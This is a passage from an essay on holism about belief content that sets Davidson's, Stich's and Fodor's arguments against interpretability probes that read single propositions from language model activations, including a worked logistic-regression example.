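# Holism about belief content and probes that read single propositions from neural networks

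## Holism about belief content and what a probe measures

Holism about belief content is the thesis in the philosophy of mind that the content of any one belief depends on many of the person's other beliefs. Its best-known defenders, W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, had human beings in mind. Since the early 2020s, computer scientists have been training small classifiers, called probes, on numbers taken from inside a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word). A probe classifies one proposition at a time as true or false, and some researchers describe this as measuring what the model believes. A holist has reason to find that description odd, because if the belief that the key is in the chest needs many other beliefs in order to be that belief at all, it is not obvious how a classifier could find it in a single list of numbers.

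### Attitudes, contents and vehicles

A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form of an attitude report as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A is the attitude and P is the proposition. Someone who believes that the chemist is open and someone who hopes that it is have different attitudes to the same proposition.

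The content of a belief is what follows the word "that" when we report the belief, the way the world would have to be for the belief to be true. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. On a road map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the roads is the content. A coffee stain can damage the lines without changing the roads. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies this distinction to neural networks and rightly criticizes interpretability researchers for using the word "feature" for both a dog's snout in a picture and the units in the network that respond to snouts.

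Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, makes the same distinction with an adding machine. An engineer can describe the machine purely by its physical states: going into one state and then another causes it to go into a third. It counts as adding only under a mapping that assigns numbers to the states so that the third state always gets the sum of the other two. The states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents. But such mappings are easy to find, as Egan notes, and most philosophers want a stronger relation between a vehicle and what it stands for, perhaps a causal one or one based on evolutionary function. Egan's own position is that the vehicles are real, while the contents are assigned for practical purposes. Mace and Roskies discuss this position in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, in connection with a 2025 book.

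Beliefs can also be occurrent or dispositional. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought crosses his mind only now and then, and the belief is occurrent while it does. The rest of the time, when he is asleep or busy with something else, the belief is only dispositional.

For a representationalist, having a belief means having an inner state with the right content and the right causal role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites. Something in Kai's memory then carries that information, and days later, during a video about molluscs, it leads Kai to mention the fact to a child. The causal role matters as much as the storage. Even for Jerry Fodor, who took beliefs to be something like sentences in an inner language, a representation that never entered into any inference or decision would not be a belief.

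Interpretivists hold that to have a belief is to be a system whose best overall interpretation ascribes that belief. If Heddy boards up the windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions, the pattern makes sense once an observer ascribes to Heddy the belief that a hurricane may be coming, along with related beliefs and desires. Heddy need not have a separate inner item that is the hurricane belief. Davidson held a view of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* summarises it as the view that concepts such as belief refer to overall patterns in behaviour, not to discrete entities.

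### Content holism

Content holism is the thesis that a state has its content only through its relations to many other attitudes. On this view, nobody could have only one belief, and a state would no longer be the same belief if the attitudes around it were different enough.

*Davidson's Holism* quotes Davidson's example of the thought that a piece of ice is melting. Davidson held that nobody can have this thought without many true beliefs about ice and its connection with water, cold and solidity. A guest might point at a glass and say that the ice is melting, but deny that ice is cold, that it has anything to do with water, that melting things turn liquid, and that the lump in the glass was ever solid. It would be hard to say what the guest believes, even though the words are familiar.

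One could take that difficulty to be only about evidence, since an interpreter has to weigh everything a speaker does before settling on any one ascription. *Davidson's Holism* calls this methodological holism and distinguishes it from constitutive holism, on which attitudes are what they are through their relations to one another. Content holism is the constitutive thesis. The need to weigh all the evidence together doesn't establish it because, as Ludwig (1993) observes in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, we do the same when choosing any theory, including a theory of comets, and nobody concludes that comets depend on one another for being comets.

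Holism about belief content comes in stronger and weaker versions. Ludwig defines an extreme version on which the content of each of a thinker's beliefs depends on the content of all the others. On this version, two people can share one belief only if they share them all, and anyone who learns something new replaces all their old beliefs with different ones. Ludwig doubts that anyone has seriously held this view and argues that it contradicts itself. But Gilbert Harman came close when he wrote, "What our words mean depends on everything we believe" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*).

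Atomism is the opposite extreme. Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, defines it as the view that beliefs have their contents independently of their relations to any other beliefs, and adds that Fodor accepted the consequence that there could be a "punctate" mind with exactly one belief. Molecularism, which lies in between, holds that a content depends on a small part of the web of beliefs, small enough that people with very different theories can share it. For example, to think of someone as a bachelor, one must think of that person as a man who has never married, but one's opinions about bachelors' housekeeping are irrelevant. The encyclopedia's entry on belief gives the example of Ani and Sanjay, who both believe that salmon are fish, though Ani thinks that whales are fish too. An atomist will normally say that they share one belief about salmon, while a holist will say that they have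 two slightly different ones.

Even without the extreme version of holism, probes face a problem if the belief about the ice requires many other beliefs about ice and water, because a probe takes one vector as input and gives a result for one proposition.

### From a sentence to a vector

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model works. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A model such as GPT-2 then adds to the embedding a second list of the same length, which encodes the token's position, because the network has no other information about word order.

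The lists now pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" picks up information from "New", and the list for "in" from the whole phrase. A small conventional neural network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the program converts the list at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

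An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer while it processes an input. This list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes in detail, computes 768 numbers per token at each of its 12 layers. If each word of the prompt is one token, four words therefore produce 4 × 12 × 768 = 36,864 numbers. The larger models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 36 layers of 2,880 numbers, and Meta's Llama 70B, with 80 layers of 8,192. In Llama 70B, the same four words produce 320 vectors, which contain more than 2.6 million numbers. A typical probe receives one of these vectors, often one for the last token, because attention can combine information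 from the whole sentence only at that token.

Activations exist only while the network is running. The weights, the numbers set by training that the layers use to transform one activation into the next, stay the same from one input to another. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects this difference to the case of Harry and the ties. A network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations, and its dispositional attitudes would be in its weights. Chalmers leaves open whether such a system has a mind. He proposes a looser class of "generalized" propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, so that research can proceed before that question is settled.

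### How a linear probe works

To train a truth probe, a researcher collects a set of statements and labels each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The researcher runs every statement through the model, saves the activation at a chosen layer, and trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans in the same way. Its example is a 2024 probe by Bürger and colleagues on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, which classified 94 per cent of its test statements correctly after some preparatory processing. Training changes the probe but not the language model. The probe receives only the activation and, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress, has no access to the sentence.

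The commonest kind is logistic regression, the method of *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) among many others. Its formula is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length (the probe's own weights, separate from the model's), and b is a single number. The product w·h is the number you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the label is 1.

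Suppose activations had only two dimensions, as in a toy picture by Herrmann and Levinstein. Take h = (0.8, −0.3), w = (2, 1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) = 1.3, adding b gives 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.449), or about 0.69. The probe gives this statement a 69 per cent chance of being labelled "true".

During training, the penalty for each statement is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. Here the penalty is −ln 0.69, about 0.37, if the statement is true, and −ln 0.31, about 1.17, if it is false. If it is false, one step of gradient descent with step size 1 reduces the penalty by subtracting 0.69 × h from w and 0.69 from b. That gives w = (1.45, 1.21) and b = −1.19, and the probe's output for the same activation falls to about 0.40. Training repeats such steps over all the statements until the total penalty stops falling.

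With the original numbers, p is one half wherever 2h₁ + h₂ = 0.5, which is a straight line across the plane. The probe classifies every point on one side as true and every point on the other side as false, and w is an arrow perpendicular to the line, pointing to the "true" side. With 8,192 dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface, but w is still an arrow, which is why researchers speak of directions in activation space.

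The value p is the probe's estimate of a label, not the model's own confidence. The labels record what the researcher takes to be true, regardless of what the model may "think". A direction that predicts these labels well could represent some other property that true statements tend to share. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its own truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

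### Three things called localizing a proposition

Some researchers look for a truth direction, a single w that works for all statements. In closely related work, *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained logistic-regression probes on every layer of several models to separate passages that a source text supports from passages that the model made up, and the results favoured one shared direction. Such a direction picks out a property that statements about Paris and statements about salmon can share. It cannot distinguish "Paris is in France" from "salmon are fish", because both are true. The researcher supplies the proposition by choosing which sentence to feed in. If a truth direction locates any part of a belief, that part is more plausibly the attitude of holding something true than the content.

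A different kind of probe reads one named proposition. It needs a small world in which the researcher can look up, at every moment, whether the proposition holds. Chalmers reviews several cases. Belinda Li and colleagues trained a network on text about a miniature world and then trained probes for propositions such as *contains(chest, key)*. Kenneth Li and colleagues did the same with a network trained on the board game Othello, training probes to detect from its activations whether, for example, there was a black tile on square e4. These networks are tiny by current standards; the one in *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) has 8 layers and 512 numbers per token. An Othello board has 64 squares, each black, white or empty, which makes 192 elementary propositions, and each proposition needs its own probe weights. These probes do concern particular contents. Feng and colleagues also assembled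 propositions from parts. One probe finds a name, another finds a country, and a third determines which name goes with which country, so that together they yield *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*.

Researchers can also trace a stored fact to particular weights without using a classifier. Meng and colleagues (again in Chalmers's account) gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it output "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer gave that output, then restored the original activations one location at a time and recorded which restorations brought "Paris" back. Apart from the final layer, where an effect is expected, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, and researchers can make the model output "Rome" by adjusting the weights there. This method identifies a state by its effects later in the network rather than by its correlations,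 as a probe does. It also bears on dispositional belief, since the weights are there whether or not anyone is asking about the tower.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. For example, a network might have a direction that separates true statements from false ones very well, but not store the fact about the Eiffel Tower in any particular place.

### The apparent conflict

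Fodor's followers like to compare beliefs to sentences on a chalkboard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on belief, holism appears to be incompatible with that picture, because a sentence can be on the board or off it whatever else is written there. Probes can look like a way of reading the board. Set out in full, the conflict takes three claims:

1. The content of a belief depends on the whole web of attitudes to which it belongs.
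2. A probe reads the content of a belief from one vector.
3. Whatever an observer can read from a part of a system belongs to that part, regardless of the rest.

The second and third claims together imply that the vector has its content no matter what else is in the network, which contradicts the first. Philosophers have argued over the first claim for decades, and interpretability researchers offer experiments in support of the second. The third is neither a theory of belief nor an experimental result, but the first two contradict each other only if it is assumed.

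## Philosophical arguments that a belief needs other beliefs

Davidson's main argument for holism, in "Thought and Talk" (1975; Portuguese translation by Marcelo Fischborn, *Pensamento e Fala*, 2013), begins with a person who is wondering whether a gun is loaded. This person does not yet believe that it is loaded, but they must already believe other things, for instance that a gun is a weapon and that it is a more or less lasting physical object. If they had no beliefs of this kind, we would have no reason to say that they were wondering about a gun.

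People who hope, fear or notice that the gun is loaded need the same background, so Davidson treats belief as the central attitude. Across several essays he makes four claims about the background that any belief needs:

1. A belief is the belief it is because of its place in a pattern of other beliefs.
2. The beliefs in the pattern are for the most part consistent with one another.
3. Most of them are true.
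4. There are a great many of them, but there is no fixed list of which ones they must be.

### Pattern, coherence and truth

The claim about a pattern rests on the logical relations between thoughts. Anyone who believes that the gun is loaded and the door is locked should be ready to conclude that the door is locked. Suppose an acquaintance often says "the gun is loaded", never infers that the gun could go off, and always infers that it needs a wash. We would soon suspect that the acquaintance means "dirty" by "loaded", and we would ascribe the belief that the gun is dirty instead. In "Rational Animals" (1982, collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001), Davidson states the general point that a thought cannot change its place in the logical network and remain the same thought.

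The beliefs we ascribe to people have to cohere because we use them to explain what people do. A man raises his arm because he wants to attract a friend's attention, but this explains the gesture only if he also believes that raising his arm will attract it. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson's remark that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences". To explain an action this way, we have to find beliefs and desires that make it reasonable and that fit one another. If a man pulls on both ends of a piece of rope, it is much easier to say that he wants to break it than that he wants to move it in two incompatible directions at once. Davidson allows that people can be irrational, though only because they are mostly rational, so he doesn't rule out the second explanation. But it would need a lot of support, and the more contradictions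 we ascribe to someone, the less sense any of our ascriptions make.

O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, objects to this demand for consistency with an imaginary community called Gullible, whose moral code leads its members to believe whatever anyone tells them, so they hold contradictory beliefs on many subjects. Yet we understand them perfectly well once we know about the code and what they have heard. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a believer must be largely consistent, but not to the claim that a belief needs other beliefs, since the Gulliblians have more beliefs than most people.

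Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true starts from radical interpretation, his term for learning an unfamiliar language from scratch. Suppose a speaker assents to a certain sentence whenever it rains. The behaviour fits a speaker who sees the rain and means that it is raining, but it also fits one who means that the sun is shining and is wrong every time. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter has to work out both what the speaker believes and what the sentences mean, and seems to need each to work out the other. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about the evident facts and works out the meanings on that basis. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson compares this with decision theory, which works out a person's probabilities and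 values together from the person's choices.

Davidson also thinks that too much error would leave a belief with no definite subject. His example is the claim that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. Our earth is partly identified, he says, by being one of several large, cool, solid bodies that circle a very large, hot star. He doubts whether ancients who believed none of this were thinking about the earth at all.

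Few readers will share the doubt about whether the ancients' belief was about the earth. The ancients walked on the earth, dug it and sailed around on it, and that seems enough to make their mistake a mistake about the earth. Davidson says that he only wants to shake our confidence in ascribing the belief to them. In a later essay in the same collection, he holds that attitudes get their content both from their relations to other attitudes and from their relations to the world through perception. The ancients' perception of the earth therefore allows their belief to be about it. Davidson's holism is thus not the view that relations among beliefs alone determine their content.

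### The dog and the oak tree

"Rational Animals" contains Davidson's fullest discussion of cases where the background of other beliefs is missing or where we can't tell whether it is there. Its example comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple, but the dog doesn't see this, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thinks it natural and probably correct to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

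Davidson points out that this oak is the oldest tree in view. He asks whether the dog believes that the cat has climbed the oldest tree around, or that it has gone back to the tree it climbed during their previous chase. In a person these would be different beliefs, and we could usually find out which one the person had. With the dog, we hardly know what the question means. One could reply that the dog believes, of that particular tree, that the cat went up it, however the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answers that the dog must still pick the tree out in some way. If the dog thinks of it as a tree, it should have general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No particular one of these beliefs is required, but we have no reason to credit a creature that has none of them with a belief about a tree, let alone an oak.

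A belief can depend on both general beliefs and beliefs about particular things. To believe that the cat went up the oak, I may need the general belief, learned from experience, that cats can climb, and the particular belief that the cat I saw running a moment ago is still in the neighbourhood. I also need some grasp of logic. Davidson holds that whichever belief we first attribute to a dog, we soon reach others that it would need and that we have no idea how to test for.

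The problem about the oldest tree shows less than Davidson claims. English sentences may draw finer distinctions than the dog does, so that no English sentence reports exactly where the dog expects the cat to be. The requirement that a belief come with other beliefs is harder to escape. A dog that expects to find a cat in the tree presumably also has expectations about how cats move and what they do when they are barked at. If so, the dog has a small set of related beliefs, and the case supports holism without showing that dogs lack beliefs. Davidson also argues that only creatures with language have beliefs, because having a belief requires the concept of belief and that concept requires communication. He admits that he can't establish the last step, but the argument that a belief needs other beliefs doesn't depend on it.

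Successful predictions based on attributing beliefs to something would not establish whether it has them. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to say that it wanted to destroy an airplane and believed that turning left would help. Davidson thinks this observer could be justified but would still be wrong, because people with those desires and beliefs designed the missile, and the missile itself lacks the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have.

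A critic can accept nearly all of this as an account of how we find out what others believe, but deny that it tells us what a belief is. Perhaps a thought is about a gun because guns caused it in the right way, and the thinker's other beliefs only help others recognize it. Davidson assumes that an observer can tell what someone else is thinking in favourable conditions, but he denies that thoughts reduce to behaviour. Interpretivists need little further argument to get from how we recognize beliefs to what it takes to have them, because they hold that being a believer just is being open to that kind of interpretation. Davidson also holds that more than one interpretation may fit. Representationalists need some other reason to conclude that having a belief requires having other beliefs.

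### Mrs T

In *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, Stephen Stich (1983) describes a case that tests representationalism directly, because a stored sentence survives while related sentences disappear. He bases it on Mrs T, a woman who worked for his family when he was a child. As a young woman, she followed politics closely, and the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her deeply. In her sixties she still told the story often and explained how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies her memory began to fail. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting and who had won a recent Senate election. Later she forgot how the Senate differed from the House, what a president did and who George Washington was.

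In Stich's somewhat idealized account, when Mrs. T was asked a few weeks before her death what had happened to McKinley, she could still answer that he was assassinated. But when Stich asked whether McKinley was alive or dead, she didn't remember. She didn't know what an assassination was, or whether people who are assassinated die. She had forgotten what dying was and could not say whether she herself had died. When Stich asked about McKinley again, she still said that he was assassinated.

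Stich put the case to many people, and nearly all of them said that by this stage Mrs T no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Their answer is awkward for what Stich calls a narrow causal account of belief. On that account, two inner states are the same belief if they have the same potential causes and effects, including the effects they would have in combination with other states. Stich illustrates "potential" with the example of Otto, who believes that all men are mortal but has never heard of Socrates. Otto has never concluded that Socrates was mortal, but he would if he came to believe that Socrates was a man. On the narrow causal account, this is enough for Otto to share our belief that all men are mortal.

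Stich imagines that Mrs T's beliefs are sentences on a tiny screen in her head. Her illness erases them one by one, leaving her powers of reasoning intact, until almost nothing remains except "McKinley was assassinated". If someone restored the missing sentences, this one would interact with them exactly as it did when she was young. Its causal potential is unchanged, so the narrow causal account implies that she still has the belief.

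Mrs T has kept a sentence, the ability to produce it when someone asks and, by stipulation, the ability to reason from it. But she can't conclude that McKinley is dead, that somebody killed him or that he failed to complete his term, because each conclusion requires a further belief about assassination, death or the presidency, and she has lost those beliefs. On the narrow causal account, what matters is what she would infer if she had them, whereas Stich's respondents seem to have based their judgment on whether she actually had them.

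Less extreme cases produce similar reactions. An eight-year-old who announces that E = mc² may be in a state with the same causal potential as a physicist's, but Stich is inclined to say that the child has a very different belief. If the child later studies physics, acquiring many related beliefs will turn that belief into the physicist's. Stich also imagines future scientists whose theory of hydrogen is radically unlike ours, and who say that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. He reports that most people with no training in philosophy want to answer both yes and no when asked whether these scientists share our belief.

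A molecularist, who thinks that only a few companion beliefs matter, can accept the verdict on Mrs T without becoming a holist. By the end she no longer knew that assassinated people are dead, and a molecularist might regard that belief as part of what "assassinated" means. Years earlier, when she had only forgotten the result of a Senate race, nobody would have said that she had stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. So the case makes it plausible that some companion beliefs are necessary, but leaves open how many and which.

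The reaction is also less stable than it looks. In a companion chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983), Stich imagines an experiment in which Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving electric shocks. To stop them, she must press a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he wasn't. She hurries to the red button. It is then very hard to deny that she presses it because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Her isolated sentence has guided a decision, and we readily call it a belief when guidance is what we care about. The case shows why Stich had warned that intuitions about belief shift with the way the question is framed and that negative examples alone hardly ever refute a theory.

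### From some companions to all of them

Davidson and Stich both give reasons to think that a belief needs other beliefs. The extreme holist says that a belief needs all the others. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore wrote *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) largely to show how far apart these two positions are, and they begin by sorting properties into types.

An atomistic property is one that a single thing could have even if nothing else had it. Being a rock is atomistic, since a universe could contain exactly one rock. A property is anatomic if nothing can have it unless at least one other thing does too. For example, nobody can be a sibling unless someone else is one too. A property is holistic if nothing can have it unless a great many other things do. Being a natural number is a plausible example, because it is hard to see how the number seven could exist without any other numbers. Holism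 about belief content can then be the claim that being a belief, or having a certain content, is holistic in this sense. Fodor and Lepore think the usual arguments show at most that it is anatomic, and they doubt even that.

The phrase "a belief needs other beliefs" is itself ambiguous. Let B(x, p) mean that x believes p. On a weak reading, the claim is:

□∀x [B(x, p) → ∃q (q ≠ p and B(x, q))]

In words, necessarily, anyone who believes p also believes something else. The companion may vary from one believer to the next. On a strong reading, the order is different:

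∃q (q ≠ p and □∀x [B(x, p) → B(x, q)])

The strong claim is that there is one particular proposition q, distinct from p, that everyone who believes p must believe. The weak claim is only that anyone who believes p must believe some other proposition, which may differ from person to person. The weak claim can be true when the strong one is false, just as every football player needs teammates but there is no particular person whom every football player must have as a teammate.

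Many holists use Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths to argue that a belief needs all of a person's other beliefs, not just some of them. An analytic truth is supposed to be true by virtue of meaning alone, as "bachelors are unmarried" seems to be. "Bachelors eat a lot of toast" would be a synthetic truth, because it depends on how the world is. Given this distinction, a philosopher could say that believing someone is a bachelor requires believing the related analytic truths but none of the synthetic ones. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that every explanation of the distinction had been circular, since philosophers explained analyticity by sameness of meaning, and sameness of meaning by something that already required analyticity. He added that we test our statements against experience together. If an experiment doesn't give the predicted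 result, we can give up either the hypothesis or an auxiliary assumption, and we can keep almost any statement if we change enough of the others.

The argument for holism then runs as follows:

1. To believe p, one must have certain other beliefs.
2. There is no principled difference between the beliefs that p requires and the rest of what one believes.
3. So p requires all of one's other beliefs.

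If premise 1 has only its weak reading, the conclusion doesn't follow. The weak claim doesn't divide one's beliefs into required and optional ones, so denying that there is a principled division doesn't show that all of them are required. Davidson's view that there is no fixed list of required beliefs is close to the weak claim, except that he requires many other beliefs and it requires only one. His examples of the gun, the oak tree and the flat earth therefore don't support the idea that every belief matters. This is in some tension with his claim that a thought can't change its place in the network and remain the same thought. If every new belief moved the old ones, he would need a complete list after all. He can avoid this by treating a thought's place as approximate, which is probably how he should be read, though his wording sounds stricter.

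The argument does better on the strong reading of premise 1, but premise 2 still has to mean that required and optional companions do not differ at all. Quine's arguments may show only that there is no sharp or definable boundary between them. There is no sharp boundary between hills and mountains either, and it doesn't follow that every hill is a mountain. Even if there were no difference, it could be that none of the companions are required, instead of all of them. Fodor accepted Quine's criticism of the analytic/synthetic distinction and used it to argue that if holism is intolerable, and nothing separates the companions that matter from those that don't, then one can reject premise 1 and conclude that no companion matters.

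Holists can reasonably reply that if the content of a belief consists in the inferences it takes part in, then all of those inferences count by default, and anyone who wants to count only a few must explain how to choose them. Holists also need not say that each of them is true by definition. The belief that whales are fish might shape what somebody means by "fish" without thereby becoming true.

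Block gives a further reason in the article that defines atomism and molecularism. Physics students learn "force", "mass", "momentum" and "kinetic energy" together, along with methods for solving problems, because these terms have no definitions in words the students already know. This is persuasive evidence that some contents depend on one another. But the contents in Block's example belong to a single theory, which is far less than everything a student believes. A student who changes her mind about McKinley hasn't changed her concept of momentum.

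### Can two people share a belief?

The most common objection to holism is that it makes contents unstable. If every belief matters to the content of every other, two people share a belief only if they agree about everything. Suppose two people have opinions on the same 10,000 questions, with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing on each. They will disagree on about ten. The chance that they agree on all 10,000 is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000, so on the extreme version of holism they almost certainly have no belief in common.

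The same trouble arises for one person over time. Block notes that if accepting a sentence affects its role in my inferences, then rejecting it later changes that role, so what I reject is not quite what I accepted. This makes it hard to see how anyone could change their mind. Holism also causes trouble for psychological generalizations, such as that people who believe it will rain, want to stay dry and think an umbrella will help tend to take one. If no two people ever have the same belief about rain, this generalization can apply to at most one person for each such belief.

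Block lists three ways holists respond. They can replace sameness of content with degrees of similarity. They can split content into two factors: an inferential role inside the head, which varies from person to person, and a relation to things outside it, which people can share. Or they can accept the result and say there is no real difference between changing one's beliefs and changing one's meanings. Few will want to accept the last response, since it turns most disagreements into misunderstandings. The two-factor view preserves shared reference (you and I can both have beliefs about McKinley), but its defenders still need to explain in what sense our inferential roles are alike.

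The remaining option is similarity, which does not worry Davidson. In an essay in the 2001 collection, he remarks that no two people's versions of a language are identical in fine detail, and that we usually understand one another well enough for our purposes and adjust when we have to.

Stich works the idea out in more detail. In his account, to say that someone believes that p is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lie behind the speaker's own sincere utterance of "p". Stich compares beliefs in three main respects:

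- causal-pattern similarity, or how far the two states have the same potential interactions with perception, other mental states and behaviour
- ideological similarity, or how far the two believers have similar networks of belief around the state in question
- reference similarity, or how far the terms in which they express the belief refer to the same things

Which of these counts most depends on the conversation. The Soviet Union is more like Canada than like Cuba if we have been talking about climate, but more like Cuba if the subject was political systems. Likewise, when we are asking what Mrs T understands, we deny that she has the belief, because she is very unlike us in ideological respects. When she has to choose a button, her normal causal pattern counts most, and we say that she has it. Stich can also explain why there is no particular day on which she stopped believing that McKinley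 was assassinated, since her belief gradually became less like ours.

Stich defends the odd-sounding idea that believing something is a matter of degree by observing that we could line up objects that are less and less like couches, and nobody thinks this makes the word "couch" useless. Ascriptions based on similarity also aren't always vague, because the context determines how similar two things must be. A gallery visitor who calls two portraits by different painters very similar is speaking loosely, but an expert who says the same of a Rembrandt and a forgery after examining both under a microscope is making an exact claim.

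Fodor and Lepore raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose Ann and Ben each have ten beliefs about assassination and share eight of them, so we might call their concepts of assassination 80 per cent similar. This figure counts shared beliefs, but holists turned to similarity because they hold that Ann and Ben share none. If the eight beliefs are merely similar, we have to say how similar, which requires comparing the beliefs neighbouring each one.

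Stich has at least part of an answer, because he makes causal-pattern similarity basic. We begin with states that are roughly alike in their potential causes and effects, and only afterwards look at the beliefs around them. This stops the regress, provided that we can compare causal patterns without first comparing contents. But it relies on the standard that the Mrs T case was supposed to discredit. Narrow causal potential is therefore still a necessary part of the theory, and the Mrs T case shows that it isn't the whole theory. I think the similarity reply is workable on these terms, but it makes holism more modest, because the surrounding beliefs affect how well a description fits a state that we have already picked out by its causal pattern.

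### Evans's generality constraint

Gareth Evans's generality constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), requires a thinker to be able to think certain other thoughts, but not to believe them. Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that a is G, for every property G of which they have a conception, and that b is F, for every b they can think about. For example, if you can think that John is happy and that Harry is sad, you can think that John is sad. Evans limits the constraint to combinations that make sense, so nobody has to be able to think that the number seven is sad.

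The constraint concerns what a thinker is able to think, whether or not they believe it. You can think the thought that John is sad even if you are sure he is not. The reason for the constraint is that a thought has parts. When you think that John is happy, you use an ability to think about John and an ability to think of people as happy, and you can use each of these abilities in other thoughts.

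Fodor defends a similar claim, known as systematicity. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Fodor treats this as a fact about minds and explains it by positing inner sentences whose parts can be rearranged. Evans, by contrast, treats his constraint as a condition on having thoughts at all. An atomist about content can accept the generality constraint in full, because being able to recombine the parts of a thought doesn't require having any other beliefs about John.

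The parts don't have to be words, either. According to the encyclopedia, a map that can show the river north of the mountain can normally also show the mountain north of the river. But moving the mountain on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the walk to the oasis, whereas rewriting one sentence about the mountain leaves the others as they were until someone works out the consequences. Beliefs are therefore hard to change one at a time if they are stored as a map, but not if they are stored as sentences. This difference concerns the vehicles of belief, and it bears more on propositional modularity (whether beliefs are separate states that can act one at a time) than on what gives a belief its content.

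It is unclear whether Mrs T satisfies the generality constraint. If someone put the name "Lincoln" back on her inner screen, her reasoning could presumably produce "Lincoln was assassinated". But for Evans, thinking that someone was assassinated requires knowing what it is for a person to be assassinated, and she no longer knows that. She therefore satisfies the constraint if recombining symbols is enough, but not if understanding is needed. In the second case, even Evans's constraint requires some of the knowledge that Davidson demanded.

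### Holist theses from weak to strong

The arguments support several theses of very different strength, which the table lists in rough order. The order is rough because the generality constraint is about abilities, while the other theses are about beliefs. "Graded holism" is the general form of the similarity view, according to which every difference in related beliefs makes some difference to content.

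A counterexample to any of these claims needs a state that we have independent reason to count as the belief in question, for instance because it guides decisions and inferences as that belief should. Each entry in the right-hand column assumes that we have such a reason. A network that prints "McKinley was assassinated" and contains nothing else about McKinley is not a counterexample to Davidson, because he would deny that it has the belief.

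| Thesis | What it requires | What a network that violates it would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Generality constraint | Anyone who can think that a is F can think that a is G, for every suitable G they can conceive of | It can think that Greg lives in Italy and that Maria lives in Spain, but it cannot think that Greg lives in Spain |
| Anatomic belief (weak reading) | A belief needs at least one other belief, no matter which | It has exactly one belief |
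| Davidson's holism | A belief needs many related beliefs, mostly true and consistent, from no fixed list | It believes that McKinley was assassinated but has almost no other beliefs about McKinley, killing or death |
| Graded holism | Any difference in related beliefs makes some difference to content | It loses one belief about death, and the content of its belief about McKinley stays exactly the same |
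| Extreme holism | Two believers share one belief only if they share them all | It has exactly the same belief about McKinley as a second network, though the two disagree about the capital of Australia |

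## Small trained networks: are single beliefs stored separately?

In Stich's story about Mrs T, beliefs are like sentences on a small screen, each in its own place, so an illness can erase one and leave the next untouched. Seven years later, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described a network with no such separate places. They trained its 21 simple units to sort sentences about dogs, cats and fish into true and false, and argued that if human memory works in the same way, there are no such things as beliefs.

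Their argument is about whether each belief has its own vehicle, while content holism is about what gives a belief its content. Much confusion about the network comes from conflating these two issues.

### Henry's keys and Clouseau's butler

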